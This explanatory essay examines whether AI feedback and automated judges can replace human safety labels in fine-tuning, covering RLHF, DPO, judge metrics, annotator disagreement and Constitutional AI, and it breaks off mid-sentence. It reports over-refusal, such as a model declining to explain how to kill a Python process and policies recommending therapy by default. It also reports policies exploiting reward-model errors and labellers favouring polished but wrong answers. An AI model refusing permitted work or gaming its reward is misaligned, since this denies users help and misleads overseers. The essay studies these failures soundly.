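# Whether automated reward models can replace human preference data for safety fine-tuning

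## How a reward steers safety fine-tuning, and what replacing human labels can mean

Safety fine-tuning is a late stage in building a language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Developers take a model that already produces fluent text and train it further to decline dangerous requests while still answering ordinary ones. The earlier stage can't do this because it only teaches the model to predict the next word in a huge body of text, including plenty that is false, abusive or dangerous to follow. Fine-tuning therefore needs a signal that marks some responses as better than others. At first that signal came mainly from people, who read two responses to the same request and picked the better one. Human comparison is slow and expensive, and much of the signal now comes from other language models.

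The model being trained is called the policy. A reward model scores the policy's responses, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) when the reward comes from human labels, and reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF) when a model supplies the labels or scores instead.

### From demonstrations to a reward

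*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu et al., 2022) set out the pipeline that most later work follows. The team at OpenAI worked with about 40 contractors to produce InstructGPT, the predecessor of ChatGPT.

The pipeline starts with supervised fine-tuning. People write good answers to a set of prompts (about 13,000 in this case), and the policy learns to imitate those answers. This approach is limited because someone has to write every answer. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, point out that questions of safety, politeness and tone rarely have one correct response, and that people often find it much easier to compare two answers than to write an ideal one.

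The next step is therefore to collect preference pairs, each made up of two responses to one prompt and a label marking which is better. To get more pairs from each hour of labour, Ouyang and colleagues asked each labeller to rank between four and nine responses to a prompt. A ranking of nine responses yields 36 pairs. They did this for about 33,000 prompts.

The pairs then serve to fit a reward model. Developers take a language model, remove the final layer that chooses words, and put in a layer that outputs one number. This is a scalar reward model. To connect its numbers to human choices, they use the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from the 1950s for contests between two items. For a prompt *x* and two responses with scores *r*, the probability that a person prefers response 1 is

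$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2))}}$$

Say the reward model gives one response 1.2 and the other 0.2. The difference is 1, and the formula gives a probability of about 0.73 that a person would pick the response with the higher score. Training compares that prediction with what the labeller actually chose. With $y_w$ for the chosen response, $y_l$ for the rejected one and σ for the S-shaped function on the right of the formula above, the loss on one pair is

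$$\text{loss} = -\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big)$$

If the labeller picked the response scored 1.2, the loss is 0.31 and the scores move a little further apart. If the labeller picked the other response, the loss is 1.31 and the correction pushes the scores closer together, about 2.7 times as strongly. Over many thousands of pairs, the scores settle where they best predict the labellers' choices.

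The formula uses only the difference between two scores, so scores of 101.2 and 100.2 would give the same 0.73. Ouyang and colleagues had to set a zero point by hand, shifting the scores so that the contractors' own written answers averaged 0. A scalar reward model ranks responses but has no line between acceptable and unacceptable ones. This is a problem for safety, because the less dangerous of two dangerous answers scores higher, and the score alone doesn't show that both are bad. Judging whether an answer is acceptable requires something else, such as a guard classifier, a model trained to mark text as safe or unsafe under a fixed list of harms.

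In the last step, reinforcement learning, the policy writes responses to new prompts (31,000 of them for InstructGPT, with no human labels attached), the reward model scores each response, and an algorithm adjusts the policy to make high scores more likely. The quantity that training tries to raise is

$$\mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big)$$

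Here π is the policy and $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the model after supervised fine-tuning, from which the policy starts. The second term, the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, measures how far the policy's probabilities have moved from those of the starting model, and β sets how strongly the objective penalizes that movement. With β at 0.1, a response that is 20 times as likely under the policy as under the starting model receives a penalty of about 0.3 points of reward.

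The penalty is there because the reward model was trained on responses similar to the starting model's, and its scores are less reliable for responses that differ more. If the responses drift far enough, the score can keep rising while the quality it is meant to measure falls, which researchers call reward over-optimisation. Developers differ on how much the penalty helps. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) at Anthropic gave it a weight of only 0.001 and thought it might be unnecessary.

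No person reads anything during this last step. Human judgement reaches the policy only through the demonstrations and the reward model, so taking that judgement from another source is a natural idea.

### Using the pairs without a reward model

The separate reward model is not essential either. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, started from the fact that the objective above has a known best solution. For each response, the ideal policy takes the starting model's probability, multiplies it by $e^{r/\beta}$, and rescales so that the probabilities add up to one. Read backwards, this expresses the reward through the policy: it equals $\beta \log(\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ plus a term that depends only on the prompt. Two responses to the same prompt share that term, so it cancels when Bradley-Terry takes the difference. What remains is a loss that contains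 only the policy's own probabilities:

$$-\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right)$$

Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the policy to raise the probability of the chosen response relative to the rejected one, with the most weight on pairs that the policy currently orders wrongly. It needs no reward model, reinforcement learning or new responses during training, but a person or a machine must still label the pairs.

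### Why safety takes two measurements

A policy that refuses everything never gives a dangerous answer, but it is useless. Bai and colleagues collected separate sets of pairs for helpfulness and harmlessness, and found that a reward model trained mainly on one quality did much worse than chance at judging the other. A flat refusal is often both the less harmful response and the less helpful one, which may help explain this. Early in the project, many of their policies showed a mild form of blanket refusal, recommending therapy or professional help whenever a user expressed any displeasure. A stock reply such as "I can't answer that" was probably enough for a very good harmlessness score, and it is easier to learn than being helpful. They partly fixed this by training on a larger share of helpfulness prompts.

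Over-refusal occurs when the policy declines a request it should have answered. For example, Llama-2, an older model from Meta, declined to explain how to "kill a Python process", which means to stop a program. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026) traces over-refusal to training on harmful requests paired with refusals. Those requests contain both harmless and harmful wording, and the model comes to associate both with refusing.

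That example comes from an audit of 21 openly downloadable models by Al Hasan and Biswas (2026), in *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*. They measured how often each model refused benign prompts and how often it produced unsafe content when the prompt was toxic. These are some of their results on one benchmark, OR-Bench:

| Model | Refuses benign prompts | Unsafe answers to toxic prompts |
|---|---|---|
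| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.80% | 0.16% |
| Llama-3-8B | 11.12% | 0.30% |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 0.26% | 29.71% |
| Airavata-7B | 40.70% | 11.70% |

Airavata refused two in five harmless prompts and still gave unsafe answers to more than a tenth of the toxic ones. Across all 21 models, the correlation between the two rates was −0.032, so how often a model refuses harmless prompts barely predicts how often it gives unsafe answers. I would not conclude from this that the two never trade off.

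 The comparison is between finished models from different developers, and within a single training run Bai and colleagues did find a tension.

The over-refusal rate is also easier to measure reliably than the rate of unsafe answers. Al Hasan and Biswas had two language models grade every response. The graders' over-refusal figures correlated at 0.990, but their figures for unsafe answers correlated at only 0.356. The unsafe rate of Llama-3.1-8B was 0.11% according to one grader and 1.12% according to the other. They disagreed mostly on answers that included a partial disclaimer or gave indirect help.

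### Measuring whether a judge agrees with people

This kind of grader is an automated judge, a language model prompted or trained to give a verdict or rating on a response, often with reasons. Developers check its verdicts against a gold set, a small set of responses that people have labelled carefully. They commonly use four measures, all of which treat "unsafe" as the label to detect.

- Accuracy, or raw agreement, is the share of all responses on which the judge's verdict matches the human one.
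- The false negative rate is the share of unsafe responses that the judge marks as safe.
- The false positive rate is the share of safe responses that the judge marks as unsafe.
- Cohen's kappa is agreement after subtracting what chance alone would produce. With $P_o$ for the observed agreement and $P_e$ for the agreement expected by chance, it is

$$\kappa = \frac{P_o - P_e}{1 - P_e}$$

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no better than chance. Take 100 responses, of which people marked 90 as safe, and a "judge" that outputs "safe" every time. It agrees with people on 90 of the 100. But chance agreement is also 0.90, because a rater who always answers "safe" will match the human label whenever that label is "safe". Kappa is therefore (0.90 − 0.90) / (1 − 0.90), or 0. Compare a judge that catches eight of the ten unsafe responses and wrongly flags nine of the safe ones:

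| | Accuracy | False negative rate | False positive rate | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always outputs "safe" | 90% | 100% | 0% | 0 |
| Catches 8 of 10, wrongly flags 9 of 90 | 89% | 20% | 10% | 0.53 |

On accuracy the useless judge wins.

Something similar happened with two real judges that Meta researchers tested on 1,000 responses, 83 of them violations (Collot, Fraser and colleagues, 2025, *Balanced Accuracy*). Judge B had the higher accuracy, 0.90 against 0.85 for Judge A, but it missed 36 violations where Judge A missed 20. Kappa also favours Judge B, at about 0.42 to 0.38 when calculated from the paper's counts. Collot and colleagues recommend balanced accuracy, the average of the share of violations caught and the share of safe responses passed, which puts Judge A ahead by 0.81 to 0.75. Balanced accuracy still gives the two error rates equal weight, so a developer who worries more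 about missed violations than false alarms will want to see them separately.

Kappa can also be close to zero despite high raw agreement when violations are very rare. Suppose people mark two responses in 100 as unsafe and the judge flags two different ones. Raw agreement is 96%, but kappa is slightly below zero. *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026), a benchmark of rule-breaking by coding agents, reports that one judge had a kappa of 0.85 on unauthorised file reading but −0.01 and −0.02 on two kinds of violation that hardly ever occurred. For this reason, *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) reports percentage agreement as well as kappa.

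An overall agreement score can also hide low agreement on particular criteria. *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations of Model Responses* (2026) compared three judges with a human consensus on replies to users showing signs of psychosis. The overall kappas were a respectable 0.75, 0.68 and 0.56, but those for individual criteria ranged from 0.34 to 1.00.

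### Three jobs a model can take over

"Replacing human labels" can mean automating the labelling of preference pairs, the scoring of responses during training, or the evaluation of the finished policy. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) makes much the same division, calling them data construction, model enhancement and performance evaluation. A result about one of these tasks does not carry over to the others, because mistakes have different consequences in each.

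When a model labels the response pairs, the rest of the pipeline can stay the same. Liu and colleagues describe the change as replacing the human probability of preferring a response with an AI's. The labels exist before training starts, so people can inspect a sample and discard bad ones. The process may also still rely on a good deal of earlier human work. For *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), a family of reward models, the labelling models received nearly the same guideline as the human annotators and up to eight worked examples from a gold set. *Constitutional AI* (2022), Anthropic's early demonstration of harmlessness training with AI feedback, started with models that had learned helpfulness from human comparisons.

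In ordinary RLHF, developers fit a model to human choices and then use it to score responses during training. They can instead use an automated judge's rating directly as the reward, with no preference dataset in between. The judge then has to grade responses that nobody has seen, written by a policy that is rewarded for whatever the judge rates highly. The policy can therefore learn to exploit any systematic error in the judge's ratings.

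When a judge is used only for evaluation, its errors may lead a developer to release the wrong model, but they do not affect what the model learned. Much of the evidence on judges concerns evaluation. In medicine, *A Scoping Review of LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare and the MedJUDGE Framework* (2026) covered 49 articles, of which 37 used judges only to evaluate and three used them to supply a training reward.

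People can stay involved in all three cases, mostly through the behaviour specification (the written rules for how the policy should respond to each kind of request), a gold set and a final evaluation.

| The model's job | Human work it removes | Human inputs that may remain |
|---|---|---|
| Labelling pairs | Choosing between two responses | The behaviour specification, as a labelling guideline; a gold set for examples and spot checks; final evaluation |
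| Scoring during training | Building a preference dataset for the reward model | The behaviour specification, as rules a judge can apply; a gold set to tune the judge; final evaluation |
| Evaluating the finished policy | Reading the policy's responses after training | The behaviour specification, as a definition of a violation; a gold set to measure the judge's errors; any human labels used in training |

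Human evaluators can judge a finished model by different criteria from those used to label its training data. Ouyang and colleagues told their labellers to put helpfulness first when labelling for training, and truthfulness and harmlessness first when judging the finished models. A developer who uses the same model for labelling, reward and final evaluation loses this independent check. If that model fails to recognise some type of harm, it will mislabel the pairs, reward the harmful responses and approve the finished policy, and none of the scores will reveal the problem.

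## What human safety labels supply and how consistent they are

A model that replaces human annotators has to label about as well as they do. That standard is lower than it may sound, because annotators often disagree about which of two responses is better, and sometimes about whether a response is dangerous at all. Some of this disagreement comes from carelessness, but some comes from differences in values that checking would not remove.

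### How developers collect the labels

For Anthropic's 2022 dataset, Bai and colleagues had crowdworkers hold open-ended chats with a language model and choose between two possible responses at every turn. On the helpfulness task, workers asked for help and picked the better response. On the harmlessness task, they tried to provoke the model, for example by asking it to help plan a bank robbery, and picked the *more harmful* response. Each chat continued from the chosen response, so the harmlessness conversations tended to get worse. The team later advised others to have workers pick the less harmful response instead, because the data they had collected covers bad behaviour thoroughly but is probably not ideal for teaching good behaviour.

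Three rounds of collection produced about 118,000 helpfulness comparisons and 44,000 harmlessness comparisons. The researchers mostly let the workers decide what "harmful" meant. At one stage, roughly 20 workers produced about 80% of the data, and the researchers vetted them on their writing quality without checking whether their labels agreed with anyone else's.

Ji, Hong and colleagues (2024), in *PKU-SafeRLHF*, took a more structured approach. Their dataset from Peking University covers 44,600 prompts and 265,000 prompt-response pairs. The 28 annotators first marked each pair as safe or unsafe, checking it against 19 categories of harm. Unsafe pairs also received one of three severity levels:

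- Minor harm is something people can deal with themselves.
- Moderate harm needs a government or professional body to step in.
- Severe harm affects whole groups and calls for national or international resources.

The annotators then compared two responses to the same prompt and recorded separately which was more helpful and which was less harmful. The dataset has 166,800 preference items, some with these separate labels and some with a single overall preference.

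One of the prompts asks how to bribe an official without leaving evidence. The first response suggests paying through an intermediary, and the annotators marked it unsafe, with moderate harm. The second warns that bribery is illegal and recommends a lawyer, and the annotators preferred it for both helpfulness and harmlessness. Another prompt asks how to steal classified information from a government database. Both responses describe ways to do it, and the annotators labeled both "severe" but still had to pick one as less harmful.

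The safe/unsafe label provides a threshold between safe and unsafe responses, which a scalar reward model lacks. Ji and colleagues used this label, together with the harmlessness preferences, to train a "cost model" meant to score harmful responses above zero and harmless ones below. When people graded responses for safety, their grades changed from unsafe to safe at a model score of about zero.

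The team had found in earlier projects that annotators labeled inconsistently even after extensive training. GPT-4, an OpenAI model, therefore first recommended a label and gave an analysis, which the annotators then refined. GPT-4 also did the first round of quality checks.

The largest AI companies still pay people to rate model responses. *Inside 'Project Lily'* (Cox, 2026), an investigation for the news site 404 Media, describes how OpenAI's contractors read a real user's prompt, summarise what the user wants, and then rate and critique a set of responses. Anthropic confirmed to the site that it also uses human review.

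### How often annotators agree

The most often quoted figure for agreement between labellers comes from InstructGPT (Ouyang et al.). The labellers who produced its training data agreed with one another 72.6 ± 1.5% of the time. A separate group who had not taken the screening test agreed 77.3% of the time.

Neither number measures agreement on safety, because the labellers were comparing responses to all kinds of requests, with helpfulness as the priority. The team at first asked them to mark outputs as "potentially harmful", but dropped the question because it required too much speculation about how someone would use the text.

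On Anthropic's data, agreement between the researchers and their crowdworkers was lower, at about 63%. *BeaverTails* (2023), the predecessor of PKU-SafeRLHF, reports that crowdworkers agreed on 82% of the safe/unsafe labels, but on only 62% of the helpfulness preferences and 61% of the harmlessness preferences. Chance alone would give about 50% in each case, so kappa is about 0.63 for the safe/unsafe label and 0.22 for the harmlessness preference. Agreement on harmlessness preferences may be lower because many pairs contain two safe responses or two dangerous ones, which leaves little to choose between them. Ordinary RLHF trains on preferences, which were the less consistent kind of label in this dataset.

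For PKU-SafeRLHF, agreement between different groups of people ranged from 83.8%, between crowdworkers and researchers, to 88.2%. GPT-4 agreed with the researchers 86.2% of the time, more often than the crowdworkers did. However, the crowdworkers saw GPT-4's suggestions as they worked, which may have raised all of these figures.

### The ceiling on a judge's score

Low agreement between annotators limits how well any automated judge can appear to do. Suppose every item has one right answer, and each annotator finds it with probability *p*, independently of the others. Two annotators agree when both are right or both are wrong, so their rate of agreement *a* is

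$$a = p^2 + (1-p)^2, \qquad\text{which gives}\qquad p = \frac{1+\sqrt{2a-1}}{2}$$

With *a* at 0.73, *p* is about 0.84. A perfect judge would match a single annotator only 84% of the time, because the annotator is wrong on the other 16% of items. A judge that is right 90% of the time would match on 0.90 × 0.84 + 0.10 × 0.16, or about 77%. This judge is more accurate than the annotators, but a developer might read 77% as a poor result.

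| Label | Agreement between annotators | Implied ceiling for a judge |
|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT, better response | 73% | 84% |
| BeaverTails, safe or unsafe | 82% | 90% |
| BeaverTails, more helpful response | 62% | 75% |
| BeaverTails, less harmful response | 61% | 73% |

InstructGPT's reward models predicted the choices of the labellers whose data they were trained on with 72.4% accuracy, about the rate at which two labellers agreed with each other. Their accuracy was 69.6% for other labellers.

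On the same assumptions, if each annotator is right 84% of the time, the majority of three is right 93% of the time and the majority of five 97%. But using more annotators multiplies the cost, so Ouyang and colleagues had only one person label most of their comparisons.

The calculation overestimates annotators' accuracy if they make the same mistakes. Bai and colleagues did not expect their crowdworkers to do much fact-checking, and the workers often preferred responses containing web links that didn't work. Suppose all annotators are misled in the same way on 10% of items, so they agree on those items but are always wrong. For overall agreement to be 73%, they must agree on 70% of the remaining items, which makes each of them right about 73% of the time overall, not 84%. A perfect judge would then match an annotator 73% of the time. A judge that made the shared mistakes but no others would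 match 83% of the time, so it would look much better than the perfect judge.

The other assumption, that each item has one right answer, matters even more for safety. If nobody ever made a mistake but 16% of annotators held the opposite view to everyone else, two annotators picked at random would still agree 73% of the time. The best possible judge would still match 84% of labels, but the 16% it did not match would be people's considered views rather than mistakes.

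So 84% is still an upper limit on how often a judge can match a randomly chosen annotator, whatever the cause of the disagreement, but the true limit can be lower. If everyone agreed on 46% of items and the rest were coin tosses, overall agreement would again be 73%, and no judge could match a randomly chosen annotator more than 73% of the time.

### Telling mistakes from real disagreement

A developer can't tell from an agreement rate which of these situations they are in. *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (Oesterling, Ren et al., 2026) separates three causes of disagreement, each with its own remedy.

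Some annotators misunderstand the task or do it badly. For example, an annotator told to label only the response may mark it unsafe because the user's question was dangerous. Such errors also appeared in OpenAI's study of rule-based rewards. Better training and quality control can reduce them, and methods such as CleanRM try to correct noisy labels afterwards.

In other cases the written policy is ambiguous and needs clarifying. A ban on "offensive language," for example, doesn't settle whether a history lesson may quote a slur. The PKU-SafeRLHF guidelines clarify one such point by stating that a safe response to a dangerous question counts as safe.

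Finally, people may understand the task and the rule but still disagree about what is harmful. The developer then has to decide whose view the policy should follow. Oesterling and colleagues add that the last two causes are hard to separate, because clarifying a vague rule often means choosing between values.

*DICES Dataset* (Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues, 2023), from a team led by Google researchers, is a good test of whether more annotators would solve the problem. The team had 123 people in the United States rate the same 350 conversations, in which someone had tried to provoke a chatbot into an unsafe reply. They removed 19 raters for poor work, such as rushing or giving every conversation the same label. If each of the remaining 104 were independently right 84% of the time, their majority would almost never be wrong.

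Yet the crowd's majority label differed from the label given by Google's safety experts on 34% of the conversations. The experts said unsafe and the crowd said safe in 30% of conversations, and the reverse happened in 4%. The raters answered 16 questions about each conversation, on topics ranging from serious physical harm to brand promotion, and a single "yes" made the conversation unsafe. The experts write the guidelines for raters, so they may have applied the finer points of the policy more strictly. Aroyo and colleagues say that more work is needed to separate sincere disagreement from noise. Whatever the cause, a judge that reproduced the crowd's majority labels perfectly would miss a large share of the conversations the experts labelled unsafe.

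Experts don't always agree either. *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026) found that board-certified psychiatrists could not reach a reliable consensus on whether chatbot responses were therapeutically appropriate. It attributes this to their different professional frameworks, so recruiting better-qualified annotators would not resolve the disagreement.

### What a majority label hides

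Disagreement between raters is partly related to their backgrounds. Saakyan, Rastogi and Aroyo (2026), in *Quantifying the Salience of Geo-Cultural Values for Pluralistic Safety Alignment*, searched 1,062 candidate records for safety datasets that reported both raters' demographics and where they came from. They found eight, and fitted a statistical model to each that allowed for differences in how strict the raters were and how bad the items were. They then tested whether adding a rater's cultural zone, a group of countries with similar values and history, improved the model's predictions. It did in six of the datasets, even after accounting for demographics such as age and gender.

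Cultural zone explained only about 5% of the variation between raters on average, and demographics explained about the same. *Modeling Annotator Disagreement with Demographic-Aware Experts and Synthetic Perspectives* (2025) likewise found only a weak demographic signal in the DICES ratings, although overall agreement was low (0.24 on a chance-corrected scale like kappa's). Most of the difference between raters is therefore individual, and a developer can't predict someone's verdict from their nationality or age.

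The differences can still change the labels of individual items. Saakyan and colleagues estimate that labelling without regard to culture would mark roughly 10% of the items in these datasets as safe even though people with one particular set of cultural values would find them unsafe.

Adding annotators corrects random mistakes, but it also makes a minority view more likely to be outvoted. Suppose a response mocks a minority whose members make up 16% of the annotators, and all of them mark it unsafe while everyone else marks it safe. A majority vote among three randomly chosen annotators would label the response unsafe about 7% of the time, and a vote among a hundred almost never would. If the dataset records only the majority label, "safe", a reward model trained on it cannot learn that anyone objected.

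DICES avoids this by keeping every vote along with the rater's gender, age group and ethnicity. Ouyang and colleagues suggest giving more weight to a group's preferences when the text particularly affects that group. This would not always make the labels stricter. *ModelCitizens* (2025) compared toxicity ratings of the same content from members of the targeted group and from outsiders. Outsiders gave lower ratings than group members to content about Asian people, but higher ratings to content about Black people, LGBTQ+ people and women. Relying on outsiders can therefore lead a model to miss harm to Asian people and to refuse acceptable requests about the other groups.

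An automated judge doesn't restore the missing views by default. Saakyan and colleagues found that language models were unreliable substitutes for raters from different cultures. Fine-tuned models did better at spotting items on which cultures disagree, and a developer could then send those items to a suitable group of people.

### Raters who use AI

Some labels from paid raters may also not come from humans. In *People Training OpenAI’s AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI*, Cox (2026) reported in September that contractors hired to improve OpenAI's models had lost their jobs for using AI to do the work. The report draws on internal documents and interviews with three anonymous contractors, whose projects can involve more than ten thousand people. One contractor admitted using AI and shared what they presented as a termination letter, which cited the "authenticity" of their work. Another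 said they saw people using AI "all the time".

Mercor, a company that supplies some of the contractors, told Cox that its contracts strictly prohibit using language models to complete projects and that it immediately removes anyone it catches. But enforcement depends largely on other contractors, who look for repetitive wording, AI-style punctuation and suspiciously fast work. Their instructions ban AI-detection software because it is unreliable. Nobody has published a figure for how many ratings come from AI, and we can't work it out from the number of dismissals, which includes only people who were caught.

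A fourth contractor, who had worked for various AI companies, said they either chose responses at random or deliberately picked the worst one. Random choices weaken the training signal, while deliberately bad choices train the model toward worse responses.

"Human label" can therefore mean only that a company paid a person to provide it. This can distort comparisons between human labels and a model's. Suppose a judge agrees with human verdicts 73% of the time, but a fifth of the "human" labels in the test set are copies of the judge's output. The measured agreement would be 0.20 + 0.80 × 0.73, or about 78%, which overstates how often the judge agrees with people. The AI help in PKU-SafeRLHF is easier to account for because the documentation identifies the model and the stage at which it was used. When AI use is undisclosed, a developer can't tell which labels to exclude. A gold set is small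 enough for people to label under supervision, so it is a safer basis for the comparison than a large batch of contractor ratings.

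## Using a model to label pairs of responses

The smallest change a developer can make is to keep the RLHF pipeline but have a language model, instead of a person, pick the better response in each pair. Whether this works depends on how the model makes its choice and which responses it has to choose between.

### Harmlessness labels from written principles

*Constitutional AI* was the first large trial of the idea. Anthropic's researchers replaced human labels for harmlessness with labels from a model guided by short written principles (the "constitution"). People still provided the labels for helpfulness.

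The method has two stages. The first produces a policy that already handles harmful requests fairly well:

1. The researchers take a model trained only to be helpful and give it a prompt meant to provoke a harmful reply. When a user asks for help hacking into a neighbour's wifi, the model recommends an app.
2. They ask the same model to criticise its reply under a principle drawn at random from a set of 16. It points out that hacking the wifi invades the neighbour's privacy and may be illegal.
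3. They ask it to rewrite the reply, and the new version advises against the hack.
4. They repeat the last two steps with newly drawn principles until they have four revisions.
5. They fine-tune a fresh model on the revisions, mixed with ordinary helpful answers.

The criticisms were often inaccurate, but the first revision still removed most of the harmful content. For large models, skipping the criticism and asking directly for a rewrite worked almost as well.

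In the second stage, AI labels replace human ones. The fine-tuned policy writes two responses to each harmful prompt. A separate model reads the conversation, a principle and the two responses, labeled A and B, and picks one. One principle is to choose the response that "a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person would more likely ...". This produced 182,831 harmlessness comparisons. The team mixed them with 135,296 human comparisons for helpfulness, trained one reward model on the mixture, and used it for reinforcement learning in the usual way. A model had also written about three-quarters of the harmful prompts.

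Crowdworkers then chatted with the finished models and compared their replies. They judged the models trained on AI labels less harmful than equally helpful models trained on human labels. The models trained on AI labels also almost never gave evasive answers.

The comparison between human and AI labels was uneven, as the researchers explain. The human harmlessness labels came from their earlier project, whose instructions probably led workers to favour stock refusals. For the new evaluation, they told crowdworkers to prefer the less evasive of two equally harmless replies. The model trained on human labels was therefore judged by a different standard from the one it had learned. New human labels collected under the new instructions might have brought much of the same improvement.

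A principle takes minutes to rewrite, whereas collecting fresh labels would have meant paying for tens of thousands of new comparisons. Policies that trained for too long became preachy, or told users "you are valid, valued, and cared for" in reply to most hostile prompts, so the team reworded some principles to discourage overreaction. This seemed to help, although the researchers judged it only by reading samples.

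### Turning a verdict into a training label

A person usually just picks a response, but a model also supplies a probability for each option. It might put 0.6 on A and 0.4 on B. A developer can train on that split instead of rounding it to "A". If *q* is the labeller's probability that the first response is better and *p* is the reward model's, the loss on the pair becomes

$$-q \log p - (1-q)\log(1-p)$$

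The loss is lowest when *p* equals *q*. With *q* at 0.6, the best gap between the two scores is log(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. If the developer rounds the label to 1, the loss keeps falling as the scores move apart, even if *q* was only slightly above 0.5. *Constitutional AI* reports much better results with unrounded labels.

Asking the labeller to reason in writing before it chose improved accuracy on difficult comparisons, but after arguing for one option, the model gave it a probability close to 100%. A label of 99% trains the reward model to score the two responses 4.6 points apart. The researchers therefore limited the probabilities to between 40% and 60%, which reduces the target gap to at most 0.41. Without this limit, the policies learned to give more extreme responses.

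The order of the responses can also affect which one the model prefers. In *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2024) had models from Google's PaLM 2 family compare pairs of summaries in both orders. The largest model chose the summary in the same position both times, and so reversed its preference, in 18% of cases. The smallest did so in 56%. The usual remedy is to run every pair in both orders and average the results. If a model gives 0.8 to whichever response comes first, each response averages 0.5 and the pair shows no preference.

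### Human and AI labels on the same pairs

Lee and colleagues also ran a more direct comparison than Anthropic's. They took existing datasets of response pairs and trained one reward model on the original human labels and another on labels from the largest PaLM 2 model. They then trained a policy with each reward model, using the smallest PaLM 2 model for both policies. They did this separately for summarising Reddit posts, helpful dialogue and harmless dialogue. The two dialogue tasks used Anthropic's 2022 data.

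For summaries and helpful dialogue, human evaluators ranked the responses of the different policies:

| Comparison | Summaries | Helpful dialogue |
|---|---|---|
| AI-labelled policy beats starting model | 71% | 63% |
| Human-labelled policy beats starting model | 73% | 64% |
| AI-labelled policy beats human-labelled policy | 50% | 52% |

None of the differences between policies trained with AI labels and those trained with human labels was statistically significant. Lee and colleagues estimated that AI labelling cost less than a tenth as much as human labelling. For summaries, they also tried combining the two kinds of labels, which did no better than human labels alone.

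For harmless dialogue, the evaluators rated each response on its own as harmless or harmful instead of ranking the responses, because many were equally safe. They rated 64% of the starting model's responses harmless, compared with 76% for the policy trained on human labels and 88% for the policy trained on AI labels. Adjusting for response length raised the last two rates to 78% and 91%, which widened the gap slightly.

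The 12-point lead is weaker evidence for using AI labels in safety training than it looks, because a refusal counts as harmless. The model trained for harmless dialogue was separate from the one trained for helpful dialogue, and nobody measured how helpful the harmless one was. Its 88% harmless rate could therefore come from better judgement, more refusals or both. With a yes-or-no rating, a mildly rude reply also counts the same as instructions for a serious crime.

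The human labels may also have been a weak baseline. Anthropic's crowdworkers often disagreed with its researchers, and a labeller that applied one standard throughout could plausibly do better than they did.

Agreement with human labels was a poor guide to the quality of the finished policy, so a developer who chose between labellers on agreement alone could pick the wrong one. On held-out harmlessness pairs, the reward model trained on AI labels matched the human choice 69.7% of the time, against 72.1% for the one trained on human labels, yet it produced the policy that evaluators rated safer. When Lee and colleagues compared two labeller prompts for summaries, the prompt whose reward model agreed less with people (74.2% against 77.9%) also led to the better policy.

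### When the labeller can't check the answer

A model can label pairs of responses well for some kinds of request and barely better than chance for others. In *HRLAIF*, Li, Xiao and colleagues (2024) from the Chinese company Tencent had GPT-3.5 label nine responses to each of 18,500 prompts in Chinese and English. They then had people check 500 pairs from each main category.

| Kind of prompt | Labels that were correct | After checking answers first |
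|---|---|---|
| Open questions | 78% | (not applied) |
| Maths | 56% | 80% |
| Multiple choice | 48% | 82% |
| Other, such as reasoning and summaries | 57% | (not applied) |

GPT-3.5 tended to favour detailed, well-presented responses whether or not they were right, and the policy learned to write them. On 240 test prompts, human evaluators preferred the policy's responses to the starting model's 58% of the time. But the share of responses they marked satisfactory fell from 62.9% to 58.3%, because the policy explained more but also made more mistakes. A developer who ran only the preference comparison would have reported an improvement.

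To fix this, Li and colleagues used the known correct answers for maths and multiple-choice questions. The labeller first checked each response's final answer, then ranked every correct response above every incorrect one and compared the reasoning only among correct responses. With this change and some extra safety data, the satisfactory share rose to 65.0%, and evaluators still preferred the new policy's responses 57% of the time.

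GPT-3.5 is out of date and current models are far better at maths, so these accuracy figures are a poor guide to the accuracy of a labeller that a developer would use today. The tendency to reward presentation when the substance is hard to check is more worrying for safety, because judging whether dangerous instructions would work can be as hard as judging a maths answer, and there is rarely an answer key.

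GPT-3.5 compared responses to safety prompts in the same way as responses to other prompts, but the Tencent team also added safety pairs in which there was little doubt about which response was better. They gave the policy 14,000 harmful prompts, discarded replies that contained refusal phrases, and had GPT-4 look for harmful content in the rest, which left roughly 1,000 harmful replies. People who checked a sample found GPT-4 right about 88% of the time. The policy then wrote a harmless version of each harmful reply, and the team paired the two versions. On a benchmark of toxic prompts about minority groups, the lowest rate of toxic replies during training was 0.31% with these pairs and 0.61% without them.

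In the human evaluation, the share of satisfactory responses to safety prompts rose from 90% for the starting model to 95% with plain AI labels and 100% with the full method. The test had only about 20 safety prompts, so each five-point increase reflects a single response.

### Choosing which rules to apply

A principle drawn at random may have nothing to do with the responses in front of the labeller. A rule about mental health is no help in comparing two answers about data privacy. Applying every rule is expensive and lets many small, irrelevant differences add up. Li, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Data-adaptive Safety Rules for Training Reward Models*, from Harvard and MIT, instead select five rules for each pair. (OpenAI's rule-based rewards also use written rules, but apply them while the policy is training.)

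They had GPT-4 write 400 safety rules and kept the 100 that overlapped least. A large model, Llama3-70B, then scored responses from 0 to 1 on each rule. Writing $\psi_i$ for the score on rule *i*, the method picks the five rules with the highest values of

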